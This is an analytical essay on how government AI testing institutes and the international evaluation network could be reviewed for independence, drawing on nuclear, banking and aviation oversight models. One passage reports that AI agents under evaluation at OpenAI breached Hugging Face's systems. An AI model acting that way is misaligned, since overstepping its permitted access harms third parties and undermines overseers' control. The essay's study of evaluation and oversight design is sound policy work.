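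The British institute's founding document emphasizes scrutiny more than growth. The institute now also discusses adoption, writing that trust in AI and its adoption both depend on understanding how it behaves. The Canadian institute has argued in an article that evaluators should be as open as possible about how they work, while withholding dangerous details such as test questions on biological weapons. This suggests that the institute wants outsiders to be able to check it, although one article is weak evidence of how an institute behaves.

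Several of these institutes answer to the part of government that most wants AI to spread. Japan's nuclear regulator was in a similar position in 2007, and the IRRS team that reviewed it showed how easily reviewers can accept such an arrangement. A parent department's name proves little, though, because a testing body has to belong to some department, and a ministry of innovation can protect an honest tester.

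### The American centre in 2026

Events in the United States suggest what a Network review would have to deal with. In May 2026 CAISI's access to AI models appeared better than ever. That month it agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which reflected Lutnick's directives and the president's AI plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

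A month later CAISI stopped publishing its findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order on AI.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing, partly for promotional reasons. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) presents openness as a way to keep America's competitive edge, and his letter praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones. A duty to promote an industry can therefore favour publication, at least when the results embarrass a foreign competitor. But if an institute published only when doing so helped its industry,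 this selection would make even its adverse findings unreliable.

In September President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST still describes it as industry's main point of contact, now for "commercial SI systems" (*Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

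An Associated Press report of 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), said the centre had no permanent head. One director had lost the job within days in April and the next resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST to fill in. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics feared that findings might be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more of both.

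The reports do not show capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, which would require evidence that AI companies intended and helped to cause the change. They describe political control, which is also what Stein sees at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. OpenAI's lobbying could mean that the centre is too friendly, or that the company wants a credible tester. A reviewer who looked only for company influence might clear the centre and miss the most important fact about it, which is that political officials decide whether anyone outside government sees its results.

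The government may have had a good reason for the pause, since reports on what the best models can do in cyberattacks might help attackers. The Network also treats what evaluators should share as an open question. The government's reason would be easier to assess if it had published its rules. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it.

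### Whether dropping "safety" changed the work

People disagreed about the 2025 renaming of the American institute. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by an advocacy group, included a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) thought the change marked a deeper turn away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and competitiveness.

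Both were partly right. The centre went on testing for dangerous capabilities and signed up more companies. Even in late 2026, NIST was asking for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives someone attempting a task. But Lutnick's statement also gave the centre duties towards industry, which was more than a change of name. The largest change to its work came a year after it dropped "safety" from its name, when it stopped publishing reports.

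The Network seems to have narrowed its focus, though only moderately. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reported that a draft document explained the new name as a "re-focus" of priorities, and the British announcement used the same word. Testing was one of the Network's four areas from the start. In 2024 the members also planned to work on how to interpret tests, but their first guide leaves interpretation out. They put research on risks first in 2024. By February 2026 they were asking whether evaluators should work from an account of how a model might cause harm, and noting that tests do not always measure risk.

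The Network has not necessarily abandoned safety. Its guide lists assessing the risk of cyber misuse as one reason to run a test, and the members may cover the missing subjects later. People also have to settle how to measure what a model can do before they can judge how dangerous it is. But the narrower focus makes the Network a less natural reviewer. Capture would often show up in how an institute responded to a worrying result, and a body that confines itself to measurement has little reason to examine that response.

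### How promotion would enter a Network review

The visiting reviewers would be the most likely source of bias in a Network review, whereas in an IRRS mission the visiting regulators are the main protection against bias from IAEA headquarters. The Network has no statute or strong secretariat. Britain coordinates it, but it has no head who is publicly committed to expanding the industry, as the IAEA's Director General is. The reviewers would bring their own governments' policies, and no rule like Article 8(2) of the nuclear safety convention requires their institutes to be separate from bodies that promote AI.

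Suppose an American official joined a team reviewing the EU AI Office, and the team found signs that the Office had softened a test of an American model. Under the 2025 statement, the official's employer must guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A softer test would suit that policy, so the official would have little reason to pursue the finding. If the Office had instead been strict with the same model, the official might quickly suspect that European companies had influenced the Office.

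The American centre openly represents its government in the Network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the centre takes part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will keep advocating American interests there. Other governments presumably do the same less openly.

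One advantage the Network has over the IAEA is that its members have different national interests, whereas a bias at IAEA headquarters could affect every mission in the same direction. A French reviewer has no obvious reason to protect an American developer, and a mixed team might catch what a single country would overlook. But national differences would not cancel a bias that all the members shared. They have all endorsed the idea that testing supports adoption, and a finding that one of them can't be trusted would hurt adoption everywhere.

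### The five questions

The Network's answers are mostly blank, because nobody designed it to review anyone.

| Question | Answer for the Network |
|---|---|
| Does promotion outrank safety? | Not in the 2024 mission statement, though later texts value testing as a support for adoption. Members differ, and the American centre has explicit duties to industry |
| Who sets scope and team? | No rule exists. Members would have to agree, including the one under review |
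| Can it publish against the host's wishes? | It has no procedure for this, and its publications so far are texts that members agreed |
| Has it a written standard? | For how to run tests, but not for an institute's independence |
| Has it found against powerful members? | It has never judged a member |

The missing standard is the most surprising gap, because the Network has written so much about testing. Its guide covers how evaluators should divide up their questions and when they should distrust an automated grader, but it does not cover who may pay evaluators or whether a developer may edit their report.

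People outside government have written such rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, asks AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. It calls for the evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose conflicts of interest. It also says that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. For a government institute, which no company owns, these conditions would need to be changed to address whether a ministry can stop publication. The letter's demand for editorial control is a reasonable place to start.

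### What other testers would notice

The best argument for the Network is that its members know how a test report can mislead even when every statement in it is true. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will accurately report a success rate of about 10%, which would not worry a minister. If it allows ten independent attempts, it will just as accurately report a chance of about 65% that the model succeeds at least once, which would.

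The number of attempts is one of many such choices. An institute could also leave the model's safeguards on, or give it too little computing power to reason properly. NAAIMES warns that testers risk badly misjudging a model's abilities if they don't work hard enough to draw them out. An institute under pressure from a developer could stop that work early and report the result as a finding. A diplomat or a general expert on regulation would probably not notice, but someone who runs the same tests for a living would ask what happened with more attempts.

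The Network's guide would help a reviewer because it recommends that evaluators keep complete logs, record the settings they tried and discarded, and document whether safeguards were on. It also describes preregistration as good practice, which means agreeing on a test plan and getting it approved before the model arrives. A reviewer could use the plan to see which tests an institute had intended to run and later dropped, including any dropped after a phone call from a developer. This would only partly solve the problem, because an institute that already knew what the developer wanted could leave a test out of the plan.

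Reviewers who test models themselves may share the blind spots of the institute they review, as well as its skills. The guide sensibly advises checking early results against the developer's published scores, in case a technical fault has weakened the copy of the model under test. It also allows comparison with other published results. But an institute that stopped investigating once its scores matched the developer's would inherit any mistakes the developer had made, and a reviewer used to doing the same might see nothing wrong.

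Members also know how access to models works. Institutes in several countries negotiate with the same few developers, so a British official could tell whether another institute had accepted unusually poor terms, such as only a few days with a model before its release. CFG mentions that some AI companies said they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work. That is encouraging if true, but it also means that companies can choose between testers. An institute might therefore try to attract them by being less demanding, and other institutes would be among the first to find out.

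Finally, the members have a selfish reason to want each other to test models honestly. They planned from the start to share results, and a small institute that can't test every model has to rely on others' results. If a larger institute understated a danger, the smaller one would pass the mistake on to its own government. Countries have a similar interest in each other's aviation regulators. This reliance makes the case for strict reviews somewhat stronger than at the OECD, where most members don't depend on one another's tests.

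### Reviewers who would also be reviewed

The network has only ten members, so institutes would soon be reviewing their own reviewers. If each member were reviewed once, by three of the other nine chosen at random, there would be about a 70% chance that the host also helped to review at least one of its reviewers. IRRS teams have the same problem, but the team that went to China came from 17 countries, so one reviewer hoping for a favour in return would have had less influence.

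The Network could not easily make its teams larger, because expertise is spread so unevenly among its members. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget by the Associated Press's estimate. Many of the people best able to examine another institute's tests probably work in London, so a review of the British institute would have to do without them. The review would also fall to a group that Britain coordinates and whose guide recommends Inspect, British testing software.

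The two strongest members also have the most influence over what counts as good practice. NIST noted with satisfaction that the Network's points of agreement reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. A reviewer that judged CAISI by those points would be using a standard CAISI had helped to write. This would matter a good deal if the Network ever wrote a rule about independence, though it matters little for a rule about statistical error.

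The American centre would be the hardest to review. It has testing agreements with developers including five American companies whose models the other institutes also want to examine, mostly through voluntary cooperation. An institute that signed a report criticising White House control over the centre might worry about losing access to those models. It would also know that the United States could leave the Network, since no treaty binds members to stay.

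The Network has not so far raised the centre's silence in its public statements. When the British institute reported on the Seoul meeting in July, the month after the pause in American publications, it listed the United States among the members and didn't mention the pause. The Network had no duty to comment, so this isn't evidence of leniency. But it suggests that it would be a large change for these ten bodies, which meet to agree on testing methods, to start telling each other's governments that their institutes are not independent.

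## Ways to make a reviewer with a promotional duty credible

The simplest way to stop a promotional mandate from affecting reviews is to give the reviews to a body without one. Congress did much the same in 1974, when it took regulation away from the Atomic Energy Commission. For nuclear reviews, one candidate is an international body run by regulators. Findlay's study encouraged regulators to set one up, as Nuclear Engineering International noted in 2012.

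Such a body would have no duty to enlarge the use of atomic energy. The reviewers might be much the same, since IRRS teams already consist mostly of national regulators. But the coordinator, who recruits the team and goes over the final text, would no longer work for an organisation that exists partly to get more reactors built.

This gain is limited, because the other causes of leniency would remain. Regulators would probably become more lenient towards each other out of courtesy, since the officials under review would help to govern the reviewer. The new body might also have less influence over ministers, whom reviewers usually criticise in findings on independence.

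Findlay wanted to keep the IAEA intact and valued its nearly universal membership. He thought it needed strengthening in certain respects but not a "dramatic overhaul". He also called it a "disinterested promoter", one that can recommend nuclear energy only where it is appropriate and affordable and the country has met the necessary milestones. A promoter that keeps to those conditions threatens a safety review much less than one that wants sales. But he wrote this in 2012, before Grossi made the IAEA a more eager advocate.

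Designers of international AI bodies have also had to decide whether to separate promotion from review. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) assigns spreading the technology and monitoring the rules to separate model organisations. The split isn't complete, because the monitoring body would also help countries meet the standards, partly so that they could get access to advanced AI. It would then have an interest in what its monitoring found, as the World Bank did when it advised countries that it also ranked.

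### What promotion buys

The main argument for keeping the promotional mandate is that states admit and pay for reviewers partly because they get technology in return. Findlay calls the IAEA's help with peaceful uses an essential part of the non-proliferation bargain. Budget history supports this view, since developing countries accepted more spending on inspections in the 1970s only in return for more technical cooperation. Without that help, many members would have little reason to stay, so a purely critical body might report very frankly, but only on the few countries that need review least.

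That bargain was about safeguards, however, and reviews of regulators work differently. A state can accept technical cooperation for decades without ever inviting an IRRS team. EU members host reviews because EU law requires them, and the United States hardly needs the IAEA's technical help. The argument is a good reason for the IAEA to promote nuclear technology, but a weaker reason for the same secretariat to organise reviews of regulators.

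Governments could strengthen the connection between promotion and review by giving technical cooperation only to states that host a review and publish the report. Promotion would then help reviewers gain access. The help would have to depend on hosting and publishing, not on what the review finds. Otherwise, every review team would know that a country might lose its radiotherapy machines because of an adverse finding.

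### Ranking the duties

A body can also keep both duties if its rules rank one above the other. The Basel Core Principles include such a rule for bank supervision. *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (Bank for International Settlements, 2024) describes them as the de facto minimum standards for supervising banks. Supervisors endorsed the current version in April 2024, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank use it to assess countries.

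Principle 1, as BIS sets it out, makes the safety and soundness of banks and the banking system the primary objective of supervision. It allows broader responsibilities only if they are "subordinate to the primary objective and do not conflict with it". The second condition makes the rule stricter than a simple ranking. A law that tells a supervisor to protect banks first and help the financial sector grow second meets the first condition, but it breaks the second if growth and safety conflict in practice. The rule covers only bank supervisors, but the IAEA's Statute would fail even the first condition.

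Ranking safety above promotion is easy to adopt, because it needs no new organisation and keeps the experts together. But the ranking only matters if someone notices a conflict between the two. Japanese law ranked safety first in 2007, but a METI minister who believed that the reactors were safe would have seen no conflict.

The Basel system partly deals with this by having outsiders check whether the rules work in practice. They grade compliance with each principle as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. BIS admits that the gap between the two middle grades is wide and that choosing between them may be difficult, but says it intends to force assessors "to make a clear statement". A compulsory grade would have made it much harder for the 2007 IRRS team in Japan to avoid saying whether the regulator was independent of METI as a whole.

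The Core Principles rank the duties of supervisors but not those of their assessors. Assessors may come from the IMF, the World Bank, a consulting firm or a group of other supervisors. A ranking would have to become a rule for making decisions to affect a reviewer. For example, if a team could not agree whether a regulator was effectively independent, it would have to record the requirement as unmet. ICAO's auditors already do something similar when a government can't supply enough evidence.

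A strict default makes clean reports more reliable but adverse findings less reliable. In the earlier invented example, 300 of 1,000 regulators are captured. Suppose the default leads reviewers to make adverse findings about 85% of the captured regulators and 30% of the sound ones. They then issue 535 clean reports, of which only 45 go to captured regulators, so the chance of capture after a clean report falls to about 8%, compared with 12.5% for the neutral reviewer. But 210 of the 465 adverse findings are wrong, so the chance of capture after an adverse finding is only about 55%, compared with 75%. Governments that want a review for reassurance might gain from this strictness if they were fairly confident of passing.

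Amending the IAEA's Statute to put safety first would require two-thirds of its members to agree, and many of them joined for the technology. A rule covering only the reviews would probably be easier to pass.

### Separating staff, budgets and reporting lines

The IAEA already keeps nuclear energy and safety in separate departments, but both answer to the Director General. A fuller separation would also cover who appoints the head of reviews, who controls the money and where the staff work afterwards.

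The Basel standard for a supervisor's independence would be a useful model. The head must be appointed for a minimum term, and a government may remove that person early only for misconduct, incapacity or another reason specified in law, and must disclose the reason. The supervisor's financing must not undermine its autonomy, and its budget must cover enough skilled staff, training and travel. At the IAEA, the Board could appoint a head of reviews for one fixed term, with a budget that the Director General could not cut. The head's office could also write its own press releases. The IAEA's 2022 release on India might then have mentioned that the recommendation on legal independence was still open.

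In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) suggest that the governing body of a new international AI organisation should elect the staff of each branch for limited terms, with regional quotas. They also cite research suggesting that an organisation is more credible and effective if its permanent secretariat is independent of its members. These two ideas are hard to reconcile, because an official who needs governments' votes to stay in office has a good reason not to offend them. Limiting officials to a single term would help.

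Separate budgets do little if staff still move between review and promotion during their careers. Japan's NISA had its own staff, but many expected to work elsewhere in METI later. A small review office can offer few promotions, so its best people would probably look for their next job in a larger department, possibly the one that promotes nuclear power. The IAEA could forbid such moves for a few years, but that would make recruitment harder.

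It would also lose some useful knowledge. Staff who help a country build up its regulator probably know its weaknesses better than a team that visits for two weeks. One solution is for the advisers to hand over their files to the reviewers but learn nothing about the findings until the report is final.

### Taking decisions away from the host and the promoter

ICAO and the OECD's bribery group are stricter than the IRRS partly because the country under review controls less of the process. Trager and colleagues describe similar arrangements in finance and shipping. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, judges countries on their written laws and on whether they achieve 11 intended outcomes, and puts those with weak controls on public "black" or "grey" lists. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits how its members oversee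 shipping. It can't punish a country that falls short, but other countries' ports can detain or turn away that country's ships.

In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration also checks whether foreign authorities meet ICAO's standards, and it can bar their airlines from operating in the United States. A second reviewer limits the damage if the first is lenient, but it may have its own bias, especially if its country's airlines compete with the ones it bars.

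Some changes need no treaty. Under the Basel method, assessors must have free access to information, including sensitive material such as internal guidelines, and must meet ministries, banks and auditors as well as the supervisor. BIS tells them to note any information they need but don't receive, and how its absence might affect the accuracy of the assessment. An IRRS team could do the same, so that readers would know, for example, if the regulator had refused to show the team its correspondence with the ministry.

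Choosing the reviewers by lot would be another modest change. The Core Principles recommend two external assessors with varied perspectives, so that each checks the other. If 30% of the qualified candidates are inclined to be lenient, two drawn at random from a long list will both be lenient about 9% of the time, whereas an organiser who wants two lenient assessors can pick them every time. A nuclear team needs particular skills, so the IAEA would have to hold a separate draw for each specialty.

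The larger changes are difficult because governments have to give up control before they know what a review will find. They have done so in aviation and shipping, where they need other countries to admit their aircraft and ships, but they don't need other countries' permission to run a reactor. This may help explain why states rejected compulsory safety reviews even after Fukushima.

### Certifying countries for AI

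AI may be more like aviation in this respect, because companies sell AI products across borders. Trager and colleagues build on this trade in proposing an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify countries, not companies, for meeting agreed minimum standards. It would check whether a country had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

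In a stronger version, a country would have to write these bans into its own law to be certified at all. Enforcement of international rules usually fails because each government waits for another to take on the burden. Here enforcement would happen by default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it. But if a country with a very large market left, others might follow.

The IAIO, which is still only a proposal, could review an AI institute in some countries. If a national regulator relied on an institute's tests, a serious check on enforcement would have to include the institute, and members could add a standard on its independence. The IAIO might not review an institute with no part in regulation, such as the American centre. The proposal predates the first institutes by a few months. Two of its twelve authors worked for Microsoft, though the text does not necessarily represent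 their employers' views.

The proposal calls for either the IAIO "or a separate organization" to spread safe AI technology and its benefits, but does not choose between them. Access to technology would give poorer countries a reason to join, as it does at the IAEA, but giving this job to a separate organisation would better protect the credibility of the reviews.

Another conflict is that the IAIO would monitor AI companies for countries that could not afford to do so themselves, and then certify those same countries. Trager and colleagues suggest that certification might be cheaper for a country that used this service, which is probably true, but the IAIO would partly be assessing its own monitoring.

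Trade penalties would also increase the pressure on reviewers. Chinese officials complained to the World Bank about a ranking, and a government that stood to lose its export markets would complain much harder. The proposal would give the countries with the most advanced AI a greater say on the board, as the most advanced nuclear states have at the IAEA. According to the proposal, some governments might also use monitoring to learn the secrets of companies in rival countries. An institute's files on unreleased models would contain some of the most valuable secrets, so the leading countries would have a respectable reason, as well as a self-serving one, to keep reviewers out.

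### The UN panel and the Council of Europe's convention

Two other possible hosts already exist, and neither has a duty to expand the AI industry. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 independent experts, drawn from all regions, are meant to give governments a shared account of the evidence. The panel's first report appeared on 1 July 2026 and covered AI's opportunities as well as its risks (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

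The panel has shown that it will write about a named company. Its first thematic brief, in September 2026, examined how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The immediate lesson, it concluded, was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. This is encouraging, but explaining an incident that is already public is quite different from visiting an institute and asking its staff whether a minister had stopped a report.

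The panel's mandate does not include such visits, and adding them might damage its other work. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that bodies like this depend on a fragile balance between scientists' need for freedom from political influence and governments' need for assessments that take account of political realities. If the panel called a government's institute captured, that government might stop listening to it about the science as well. The panel could more safely collect evidence on how companies and ministries influence public testers, and someone else could use that evidence to write a standard.

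In September 2024, the Council of Europe opened for signature a convention meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states. Britain, the United States and the European Union were among the first to sign. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and it binds only those that ratify it.

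The convention comes closest to giving AI a rule like Article 8(2) of the nuclear safety convention. Each party must have a mechanism to oversee compliance, and must ensure that it works independently and impartially and has the powers, expertise and resources it needs. But governments choose which bodies to name, so a country could name its data protection authority and leave out its AI institute. The treaty also lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and some institutes could plausibly claim that their work includes such activities.

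Even for a body that a government did name, the convention provides for little more than discussion. Each party reports to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and regularly afterwards, but nobody visits to check. The parties could agree to add visits later. A reviewer that answered to a human rights organisation would have no obvious reason to protect the AI industry, but it might lack people who could interpret a model evaluation and would probably have to borrow them from the institutes.

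### The Manchester Compact

The newest proposal is the "Manchester Compact", which Britain wants to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles that Andy Burnham announced on 30 November: human control of AI, openness about risks, checks by independent experts on how developers manage those risks, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. The G20 includes China and India, which are not members of the OECD.

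*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the exchange in which Burnham explained the principles to a committee of MPs. He said the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". Liam Byrne, the MP questioning him, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Embedded experts would know more than outside ones, but the public would learn little from them if the company could edit their reports.

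The compact's principles also contain two aims. Burnham described the fourth principle as "always thinking about how we maximise the benefit while closing down the risks", which leaves unclear which aim should come first. Negotiators could easily add a sentence modelled on the Basel rule to settle the order.

As Burnham described it, the compact's experts would check developers, so it could not review an AI institute. Britain's AI Security Institute would help to run the system. It is to publish details of the proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to AI companies and other countries. The G20 has no permanent secretariat, so any review would also need a host, possibly the OECD or the Network.

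The institute already has considerable influence over British policy. Burnham based his appeal partly on its letter warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. This is some evidence that a body inside a ministry for innovation can deliver an unwelcome message. But the prime minister chose to publish the letter, and a less worried one might have kept it private.

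Burnham called the principles the start of a conversation, and no other government has yet agreed to them as a compact. Britain is also putting an international agreement ahead of its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The G20 could still extend the third principle from developers to the public bodies that test their models. If the AI Security Institute wrote the draft, it would be writing the rules for checks on itself, so another government would be a better choice for that part.
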